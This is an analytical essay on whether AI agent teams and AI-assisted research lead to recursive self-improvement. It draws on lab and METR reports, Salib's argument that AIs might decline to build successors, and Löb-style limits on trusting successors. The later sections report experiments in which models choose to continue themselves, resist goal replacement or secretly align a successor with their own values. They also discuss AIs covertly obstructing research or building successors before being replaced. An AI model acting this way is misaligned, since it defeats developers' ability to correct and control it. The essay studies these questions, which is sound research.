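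Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* is less reassuring. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter about AI research, Ord finds that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a lone agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the lone agent, so in theory the team could finish in half the time. More generally, Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by ten has the same effect as multiplying one agent's tokens by three to five. This puts λ, the exponent for the stepping-on-toes effect, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

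With λ in that range, ten thousand agents would be 81 to 625 times as fast as one, so a lone agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match OpenAI's 88 hours. This extrapolates the estimate a long way, and λ could easily be lower in a team of thousands than in a team of four.

Ord and Naam could both be right, because test scores and labour are different quantities. Suppose a score rises by 10 points each time an agent puts in ten times as much effort, and λ is 0.5. A hundred agents are then worth ten times the effort of one, and they gain 10 points. A billion agents gain only 45 points, although they supply more than 30,000 times as much effective labour as one agent. The growth equations use the amount of labour, and their exponent β already accounts for diminishing returns to it. If Naam's measured curves show test scores and the models' curves show labour, part of the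 gap between them comes from the choice of units.

Naam's main worry remains even after changing the units. The equations assume that enough ordinary research eventually produces any given advance. If some advances depend on an idea that no copy of the current model would have, researchers can't learn how to reach them from a value of λ measured on easier tasks. Naam leaves open whether teams can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might need to continue.

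Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against early saturation, because the advantage of communicating grew with team size and one team solved a task that no lone agent could. But they tested at most a few dozen agents on ARC-AGI-3. Gains that are still rising at 33 agents could flatten at 300, and it is hard to predict how a billion agents would perform from a curve that is flat at 100. Such results also go out of date as models and tools improve, as the game-building and SQLite tests show. Naam accepts that the data are thinner than he would like and that the returns may change. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished the essay, wonders how much the argument matters while the models themselves keep improving.

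## Whether agent teams speed up the making of better AI

Agent teams can contribute to a takeoff only if some of their work makes AI better. The improvement must also be recursive, meaning that each gain makes the next one faster or larger. Suppose agents raise a company's progress from 10 points a year to 20 on some scale of capability. Steady gains of 20 points a year after that may reflect only a one-time boost, whereas gains of 20, then 30, then 45 would show that something in the process is compounding.

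The steady case is hard to interpret because ideas get harder to find, so the company may need better agents each year just to keep gaining 20 points. If so, each gain helps produce the next, but not enough for progress to accelerate, which would require λ to be larger than β in the growth equation.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can improve AI: better code and designs, better training data, and division of labour among agents. Spawning sub-agents divides labour, but the sub-agents may well write code or produce data, so one system can use several of these methods at once.

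### Small loops

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained an orchestrator for its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and described the method in a February 2026 technical report. The orchestrator learned by trial and error when to start sub-agents and what work to give them, whereas Anthropic's early lead agent had followed rules in a prompt. Training changed only the orchestrator's weights, while the sub-agents ran on a frozen version of the model. If both had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a good result came from a better division of the work or from better sub-agents.

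The trained orchestrator finished tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. By Amdahl's law, a speedup that large is possible only on tasks where less than about 22% of the work has to happen in sequence. Because the comparison is with a single agent, most of the speedup comes from spawning sub-agents. But finishing tasks sooner doesn't by itself improve AI. Recursive self-improvement would require the faster team to help train a better orchestrator, which would then help train an even better one.

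Tang's experiment with Qwen3.6-27B comes closer, because the model trained on records of its own teams' work, so one round improved the model that did the next. But the gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times covers both cycles together, so it doesn't show whether the second brought more than the first, and two cycles are too few to establish a trend. Tang also measured performance on benchmark tasks, whereas a recursive loop requires the model to get better at devising and judging ways to divide work.

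The clearest small example is a system that can rewrite the part of itself that does the improving. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier program in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own code. That agent couldn't change one step, written by people, which used past test results to produce an instruction about what to improve next. A hyperagent puts everything in a single editable program, where a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code.

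The process starts with one simple hyperagent. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of all versions so far, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. The parents write modified versions of themselves, which the system tests and adds to the archive. Each new version is a successor in design, but the underlying language model never changes.

Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on a coding benchmark, although they weren't tailored to coding. They also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots. Zhang and colleagues then used hyperagents that had improved on those two tasks to create agents for a third, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Earlier rounds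 had therefore improved their ability to make improvements. For example, they had given themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance.

This is evidence of recursion, but Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, tests and model all stayed fixed. A program gains a limited amount from adding a memory, and it can do so only once. Ord's doubt about agents that redesign their software while keeping the same weights applies here too.

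Creating many agents was essential to the result, but they helped in a different way from Kimi's sub-agents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the open-ended search through the archive, the system made little or no progress. The extra agents gave it alternatives to build on, and they didn't have to run at the same time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

None of these systems built a frontier model. Companies that build frontier models have published figures on how much their own agents contribute. These figures are impressive, but they mostly measure activity.

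By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The figure also doesn't show how much of the code went into making models better.

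In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the figure very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and people's poor calibration on such questions.

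A test that Anthropic repeats for every release gives better evidence of where the gains come from. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Since the task stays the same, most of this gain probably comes from better models. Faster training code also helps research more directly than additional lines of code do, because researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

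Anthropic has also tested a team of Claude agents on the open research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, where the strong model performs no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it performs as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, scored 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

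The agents worked for about 800 hours, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people work in a week. Spawning sub-agents makes that much work practical, but without a score for one agent working for the same 800 hours, we can't tell how much of the result came from using a team and how much came from the model itself. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and it would have to work on those to improve the next Claude.

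OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Six agents running for four hours, for example, count as 24 agent-hours, or three workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading this as a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Even if an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times what people supply alone, and with a λ of 0.5 that would only double the pace of research.

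An agent often accomplishes less in an hour than a person does. In the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply also grew a lot. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than any of these counts.

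According to the same report, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, up from about $150 in June and early July. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers gave agents far more work because the agents had become better at it, and some of what looks like an effect of having more agents would be an effect of having a better model.

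### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how fast the models themselves improve, which lines of code and agent-hours don't show. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from October 2025, Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

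That interval reflects uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR judges overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

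Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased internal models make a lasting increase in pace more plausible. Such an increase would be better evidence for a self-improvement loop than a single jump, but it would not show that the pace keeps rising.

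METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

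Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't see the analysis behind this finding, which would otherwise be among the most important in the report.

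There are still good reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. METR kept control of its methods and took no payment from Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below a twofold speedup, although the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The result also surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

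### Extra chips or extra labour

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that goes into training Anthropic's models, but researchers also need compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

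The pace of progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but rises by only about 46% if labour alone doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because they would otherwise run out of ways to test their ideas. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with progress that came from extra compute. If Anthropic bought more compute because its agents were producing more ideas worth testing, then AI did cause the extra progress, though indirectly. The distinction still matters for future progress, because a company can start many more agents in an afternoon, but chips cost money and take time to build. If nearly half of the effect depends on buying more chips, progress could slow when the purchases do,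 however many agents the company starts. Tadepalli concludes that the calculation supports regulations that restrict research compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same report and argues that AI must already be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has several steps:

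1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress, for instance, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 in the first step, which gives 4 to 9 here.
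3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten.

The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the second step would give 2.25. This step also depends on the assumption Tadepalli questions, because extra compute for experiments would reduce the extra labour needed. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls.

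### How much of this comes from spawning

Cotra defines a tenfold increase in labour as if each researcher experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. Giving each researcher a team of ten would achieve less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

Adding sub-agents is more like enlarging a team than speeding up its members, which counts against the idea that spawning explains most of the acceleration. To match the effect of everyone working ten times as fast, a company would need a hundred times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, or about 22 times as many if λ is 0.75. A company could start that many agents, though it couldn't hire that many people. But each agent would have to be as useful as a human researcher, and the company would have to find productive work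 for all of them.

A single good agent can save a lot of time without any sub-agents. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try far more of them with AI assistance. If an agent now writes the code in twenty minutes, most of the benefit comes from that one agent's speed and skill. Starting five more agents lets the researcher try several ideas at once, which helps only if there are enough good ideas and enough compute to test them.

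No one can calculate spawning's share of the acceleration from the published figures. OpenAI's data come closest, because they include sub-agents in the number of agents researchers run at once, but OpenAI doesn't report how much those sub-agents achieved. Better models probably account for most of the acceleration, with spawning making them more useful. Results on Anthropic's training-code test, which uses a fixed task, improved about seventeenfold in a year, and no comparison of a team with a single agent doing frontier AI research shows a gain close to that.

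An AI company could test this by giving some research groups unlimited sub-agents and others only one agent each, all with the same model and the same compute for experiments. It could then repeat the test with an older model. If groups with many copies of the old model kept up with groups that had one copy of the new one, spawning would be speeding up research much more than this evidence suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs. That would help outsiders follow automation, but the figure could rise because of more agents, better agents or both.

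Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep the self-improvement loop from amplifying itself. It expects diminishing returns from adding agents and compute to a problem, because loss and repetition will increase, and so it expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. The failures of early agent teams, which made thousands of conflicting edits, support this view. But Cursor removed most of those conflicts within months by redesigning how its agents worked together, so developers are getting better at reducing friction.

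### Whether the loop is strong enough

About six weeks before METR's report, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI numbers, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he still expects very rapid progress. He also says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

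METR's findings weaken the part of this case that relies on there being no acceleration, especially since some of the evidence comes from models that outsiders couldn't see. They don't refute the rest, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can double its pace even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Naam and Cotra agree that research gets harder as it advances, but they draw different conclusions. Naam suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Cotra infers that AI's help must already be large and growing, because otherwise the faster pace would have faded. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds is the point in dispute.

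Yudkowsky's k, the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces, makes the estimates easier to compare. A loop needs a k of at least 1 to sustain itself. If Naam's "strength" works like k, a loop that is five to ten times too weak has a k of 0.1 to 0.2.

METR's numbers also give a rough value for k. If the old pace of progress is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI contributes 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of all progress. If the pace has settled at its new level and AI's contribution comes entirely from earlier improvements to AI, then k equals that share, 0.38. The table repeats the calculation with the lower estimate of the pace, and with an AI share of 50%, the upper limit of Tadepalli's estimate.

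| New pace, with the old pace as 1 | AI's share of the increase | Implied k | Times too weak to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 0.14 | 7 |

Only the most cautious combination falls within Naam's range. METR's main figures imply a loop roughly two to four times as strong as Naam estimated, but still too weak to sustain itself.

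However, this method can never produce a k above 1, even during an explosion, because AI's share of progress can't exceed 100%. If the pace is still rising, the true k is higher than the value in the table, because AI's contribution today comes from the smaller improvements of earlier months. A single comparison between two periods isn't enough to tell whether the pace is still rising. Evaluators would need to measure it again after another round or two of models and check whether it had risen without a matching increase in chips and staff.

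The loop could also get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could do so soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

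## Whether an AI would create agents it cannot trust

As AI takes over more of the work of building better AI, the self-improvement loop could come to depend on whether AI systems are willing to do that work. Writers on takeoff have usually assumed that they would be, because an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it becomes more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry about building an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and an AI thinking of building a more capable successor is in the same position. The argument runs as follows:

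1. A highly capable AI can have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI does better if it survives and controls more resources. A more capable AI with different goals therefore threatens a less capable one, just as it threatens people.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable AI has the intended goals, and an AI would find this about as hard as people do.
4. An AI that improves itself, or builds something better, is therefore likely to endanger its own goals.
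5. An AI capable of improving AI would probably understand this danger before it could remove it.
6. AIs that understood the danger could probably cooperate to hold back, even if each was tempted to race ahead.
7. Self-improvement is therefore less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, even once it is technically possible.

The argument requires only that AIs plan well enough to behave as if they had fears or beliefs, whether or not they really do. Salib also predicts that progress will plateau for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

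### The successor alignment problem

Alignment Forum's *Successor alignment* calls the difficulty in the third step the successor alignment problem, which an AI must solve to build a more capable AI that is aligned to its builder. This looks easier than the human version because people's goals are vague and hard to write down, while an AI could exactly copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training.

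Salib explains why copying might not help. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paper clips, and it uses the same formula to train a more capable successor. If the formula counts only the clips each AI makes for itself, the two will compete for the same steel. The first AI could avoid this by giving both systems a shared score, but training doesn't reliably produce an AI that cares about its score. The successor may instead care about something that was only correlated with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

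In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib's paper-clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same score, learned to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but it would be a dangerous failure to an AI that values bending metal.

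Salib thinks the danger is the same whether the AI builds a separate system or retrains itself. In both cases the AI has to decide by its current goals, and training might change them. But building a separate successor leaves the original running, so the original can compare the successor's behaviour with its own and perhaps shut the successor down. If the AI retrains itself and its goals change, no system with the old goals remains, and the retrained AI has no reason to want them back. A cautious AI would therefore retrain a copy and keep the original in charge.

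The claim that an AI would find alignment about as hard as people do seems too strong. An AI can't read its own goals from billions of weights, as Salib points out, but it could make a successor by changing those weights only a little. It could also compare its own answers to test questions with those of thousands of candidate successors. *Persona self-replication experiment* shows in a laboratory test that some traits transfer. A chatbot persona, with help from a more capable model and access to fine-tuning, directed its own reproduction in an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and, with slightly less fidelity, in Llama-70B, which has a different architecture. The persona's own account of what to preserve worked better than the researchers' selection. But a persona is easier to check than a goal, because most of it shows in conversation. The receiving models were also not far more capable than the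 original, and an AI can compare its answers with a successor's only on problems it can solve itself.

### Proving that a successor is safe

An AI that knew its goal exactly and could write it into a successor without error would still have to trust the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents. Each agent approves a successor like itself, which approves another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

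Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a successor it could fully predict would hardly be smarter than it is. It needs a general argument: the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, and whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe.

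The agent can confirm the first part by reading the successor's code. The second part is harder to confirm because the successor's proof system is also the agent's own. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem which implies that no consistent system able to do ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. A system that could prove this would be able to prove anything. The argument starts with a false claim C, such as 1 = 2. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves, so the argument can also use a sentence L, defined as "If the system can prove L, then C is true."

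1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is mechanical. L tells it that C follows, so it can prove C.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore knows that if it can prove L, it can prove C.
3. Now add self-trust, the principle that if the system can prove C, then C is true.
4. Together, the last two steps show that if the system can prove L, then C is true. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
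5. Since it has proved L, it can prove C by the first step. It has proved that 1 = 2.

An agent that trusted its own proof system in this way could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones, so a consistent agent can't approve the successor.

Salib's argument concerns successors with different goals, but this obstacle arises even when the successor's goals are identical. The agent in the proof can't vouch for its own future self either, because that self will rely on proofs it has not yet found. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the problem extends beyond arithmetic to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics also become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

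### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can prove that a proof system weaker than its own is reliable, so it could give its successor a weaker system. But each generation could then prove less than the last, and after a finite number of generations an agent could no longer trust any successor it built.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite line of agents in which each approves the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. Both have odd side effects. In one, the agents can end up believing that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. In the other, their trust depends on an unknown number that drops by one each generation, and they can't prove it is still above zero.

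Looser rules have their own problems. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a "procrastination paradox", in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point but may leave it to a successor. Each version concludes that a later one will press the button, so none of them presses it.

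Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests restricting the second agent to proving theorems and letting the first agent decide what to do with them. Weaver's logic can handle this restricted case. Many orchestrators use sub-agents in a similar way, having them only report back. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, traces the trouble to using a proof of fixed length to guarantee future proofs of any length. Payor thinks an agent may regain trust in itself if it proves something about each new successor in turn.

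Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that some of these agents, which maximize expected value, never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that those decisions don't work against each other. In their example of how they could, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too, and miss the $10.

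Demski and colleagues admit that their results depend too heavily on this second assumption, which comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. They also call the results sketches. The results concern an agent's trust in its own later decisions, and the agent would need more than that to trust a newly trained, more capable system.

Löb's theorem is unlikely to slow a takeoff, because language models act without waiting for proofs. An AI that is 99% sure its successor will keep its goals can build it. But the risk compounds over generations. If each successor has an independent 99% chance of keeping its maker's goals, the original goals have about an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100. An AI that cared about the distant future would therefore have more reason for caution if it expected many rounds of improvement.

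### Which ability comes first

An AI refrains from improving AI only if it understands the danger and can't yet remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the result.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, on Salib's first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
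| Improve, align, recognize | Improves itself immediately and never pauses | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Holds back until it can align its successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Holds back until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities tend to come before harder ones. Most people can follow a film about dangerous machines, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Few of the ways to build a capable AI would also make it aligned, so a researcher looking for one that does will probably find ways to build unaligned AIs first. Salib also considers the last row less dangerous, because if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve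 it too.

The order has held up fairly well since 2024. AI systems do a growing share of AI research and can explain the risk, while alignment remains unsolved. If Salib's argument applied to current systems, they should be starting to hold back. Instead, METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about what happens if AIs get to decide. Current systems may not get to decide, or may not care enough about their own goals to object.

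### What models choose when they shape another model

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what five open-weight models do with control over a successor. The models gave control to the operator 96% of the time and made the successor their own continuation 4% of the time. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned the models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements, but versions taught that "I" meant their model family made the successor their own continuation 48% of the time. The rate was 44% for versions taught that it meant their goal and 43% for those taught that it meant their preferences.

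The models didn't show much concern for their own survival by default, but a small amount of training produced it. The training also made versions that identified with their preferences 24 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace those preferences, and versions that identified with their goal 8 points more likely to reject a new goal.

These are choices between labelled options in written scenarios, so they may not predict what an agent would do during a real training run. They also don't show the reluctance Salib expects, since a model that makes its successor a continuation of itself has a reason to build one.

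*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar test question. A model designing its successor can align it with the official specification, at the cost of the model's own preferences, or secretly align it with the model's own values. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that discussion of AI in the training data can be self-fulfilling. If so, how a model treats its successors may depend partly on how its training data portrays AIs that build successors.

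The AI Village project, in which agents from several companies work together on long tasks, ran a more practical experiment. *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) describes how the organizers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to train a leader for themselves. The agents first chose a model so small that it could barely use the project's tools, and began with 35 training examples. When the organizers told them to use the most capable model available, they fine-tuned another Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples of concise, decisive instructions. This leader then directed them for 20 hours over five days while they built a statistics dashboard, and they never voted it out, though they could have done so at any time.

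The organizers were surprised by how little the agents seemed to care what their leader might do. This was a single run with low stakes, and the leader was no more capable than the agents that trained it, so it posed little threat to them. Still, they were free to shape an agent that would give them orders, and they mostly tried to save time and money.

### Copies, faster chips and simple goals

An AI that feared successors could still run copies of itself. A copy has the same weights, so no further training has changed its goals. Salib replies that large groups, such as governments and corporations, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. An AI's goals may also concern only what it does itself. If its goal is to maximize the metal that it bends itself, an exact copy is a competitor. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI only for its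 own actions.

Hao and Ho's results suggest that whether an AI would create agents it cannot trust depends on what it considers itself to be. They asked models to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the substitute was identical to them, but only 18% if it came from a different model series. Versions that identified with one running process never described an identical deployment as themselves.

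Salib's reply is weak when applied to ordinary sub-agents. An orchestrator can stop a copy when its task is done, restrict what it can access, and forbid it to start copies of its own. Even an AI that had self-centred goals and distrusted its copies could get a lot of work done this way, including research on how to align a successor.

Faster hardware also leaves the weights unchanged. Salib accepts that this is a relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, but argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. A large enough increase in speed might also change an AI's priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the physical world frustratingly slow. But instead of building a factory, an AI could rent existing chips or write software that runs the same model more efficiently. Such software could be enough for Ord's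 labour explosion, and the AI wouldn't have to trust a new mind. Many efficiency gains come from training new models, though, and the AI would still have to trust those.

Simple goals might be easier to pass on to new agents than complicated ones. If so, an AI with many competing values, as people have, would hesitate longest before creating agents, while a single-minded AI would go ahead. Some of the systems that people have most reason to fear would then be the least reluctant. This only follows if an AI can identify its own goal. An AI with a goal as simple as bending metal may still fail to pass it on if it can't find that goal in its own weights.

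### Who decides, and how many must refuse

At present, developers decide whether to build the next model. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code because Anthropic's staff ask it to, and the company trains new models whether or not Claude would choose to. An AI's reluctance would slow development only if the AI refused or quietly did bad work. If it refused openly, the developers could retrain it or use another model. Salib excludes narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals from the argument, but calls it a serious danger that people could use them to improve AI.

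A developer could also train its models to refuse capabilities research. Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that the reasons for people to stop this work apply to AIs too. Manheim expects that people won't stop, because they coordinate badly when any single party can go ahead alone, but thinks that AIs may have different abilities or incentives.

If 99 out of 100 AI systems refuse to build a more capable successor, the hundredth can still build it. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers increase this chance by looking for a willing system. A company that wants a better model will keep the system that helps and retrain the one that doesn't, so over time the systems in use will be those that cooperate.

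Counting systems can overstate the problem, because a million copies of one model don't make a million independent choices. If there are ten independent models, each with the same 1% chance of being willing, the probability that at least one is willing is under 10%. Salib expects only a few AIs to be capable of self-improvement at first, which would make it easier for them to agree. They might be able to read each other's code, or predict each other's choices if they are exact copies.

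The incentives may also favour restraint. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, in which holding back is best for anyone who is confident that everyone else will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. But developers want better models and aren't bound by their AIs' agreements, so Salib also considers whether AIs would secretly obstruct human research. If the plateau depends on such obstruction, people would already have lost control of their AI systems, and slower progress would be poor evidence of safety.

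An AI that expects people to replace it also has less reason to delay building a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of what it wants if it does nothing, because its developers will soon retire it. A more capable successor would achieve 80% if it shared the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is worth the risk if the chance that it shares those goals is above 12.5%. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for AIs to stop people from developing better models, but it is also a reason for an AI to build an imperfectly aligned successor before it is replaced.

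### Dangerous before it can build a successor

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. They expect an AI to correct only what counts as a flaw by its current standards, so an AI that doesn't care about people is very unlikely to make itself care. Solving the successor alignment problem would therefore help the AI preserve its goals, whether or not those goals were good for people.

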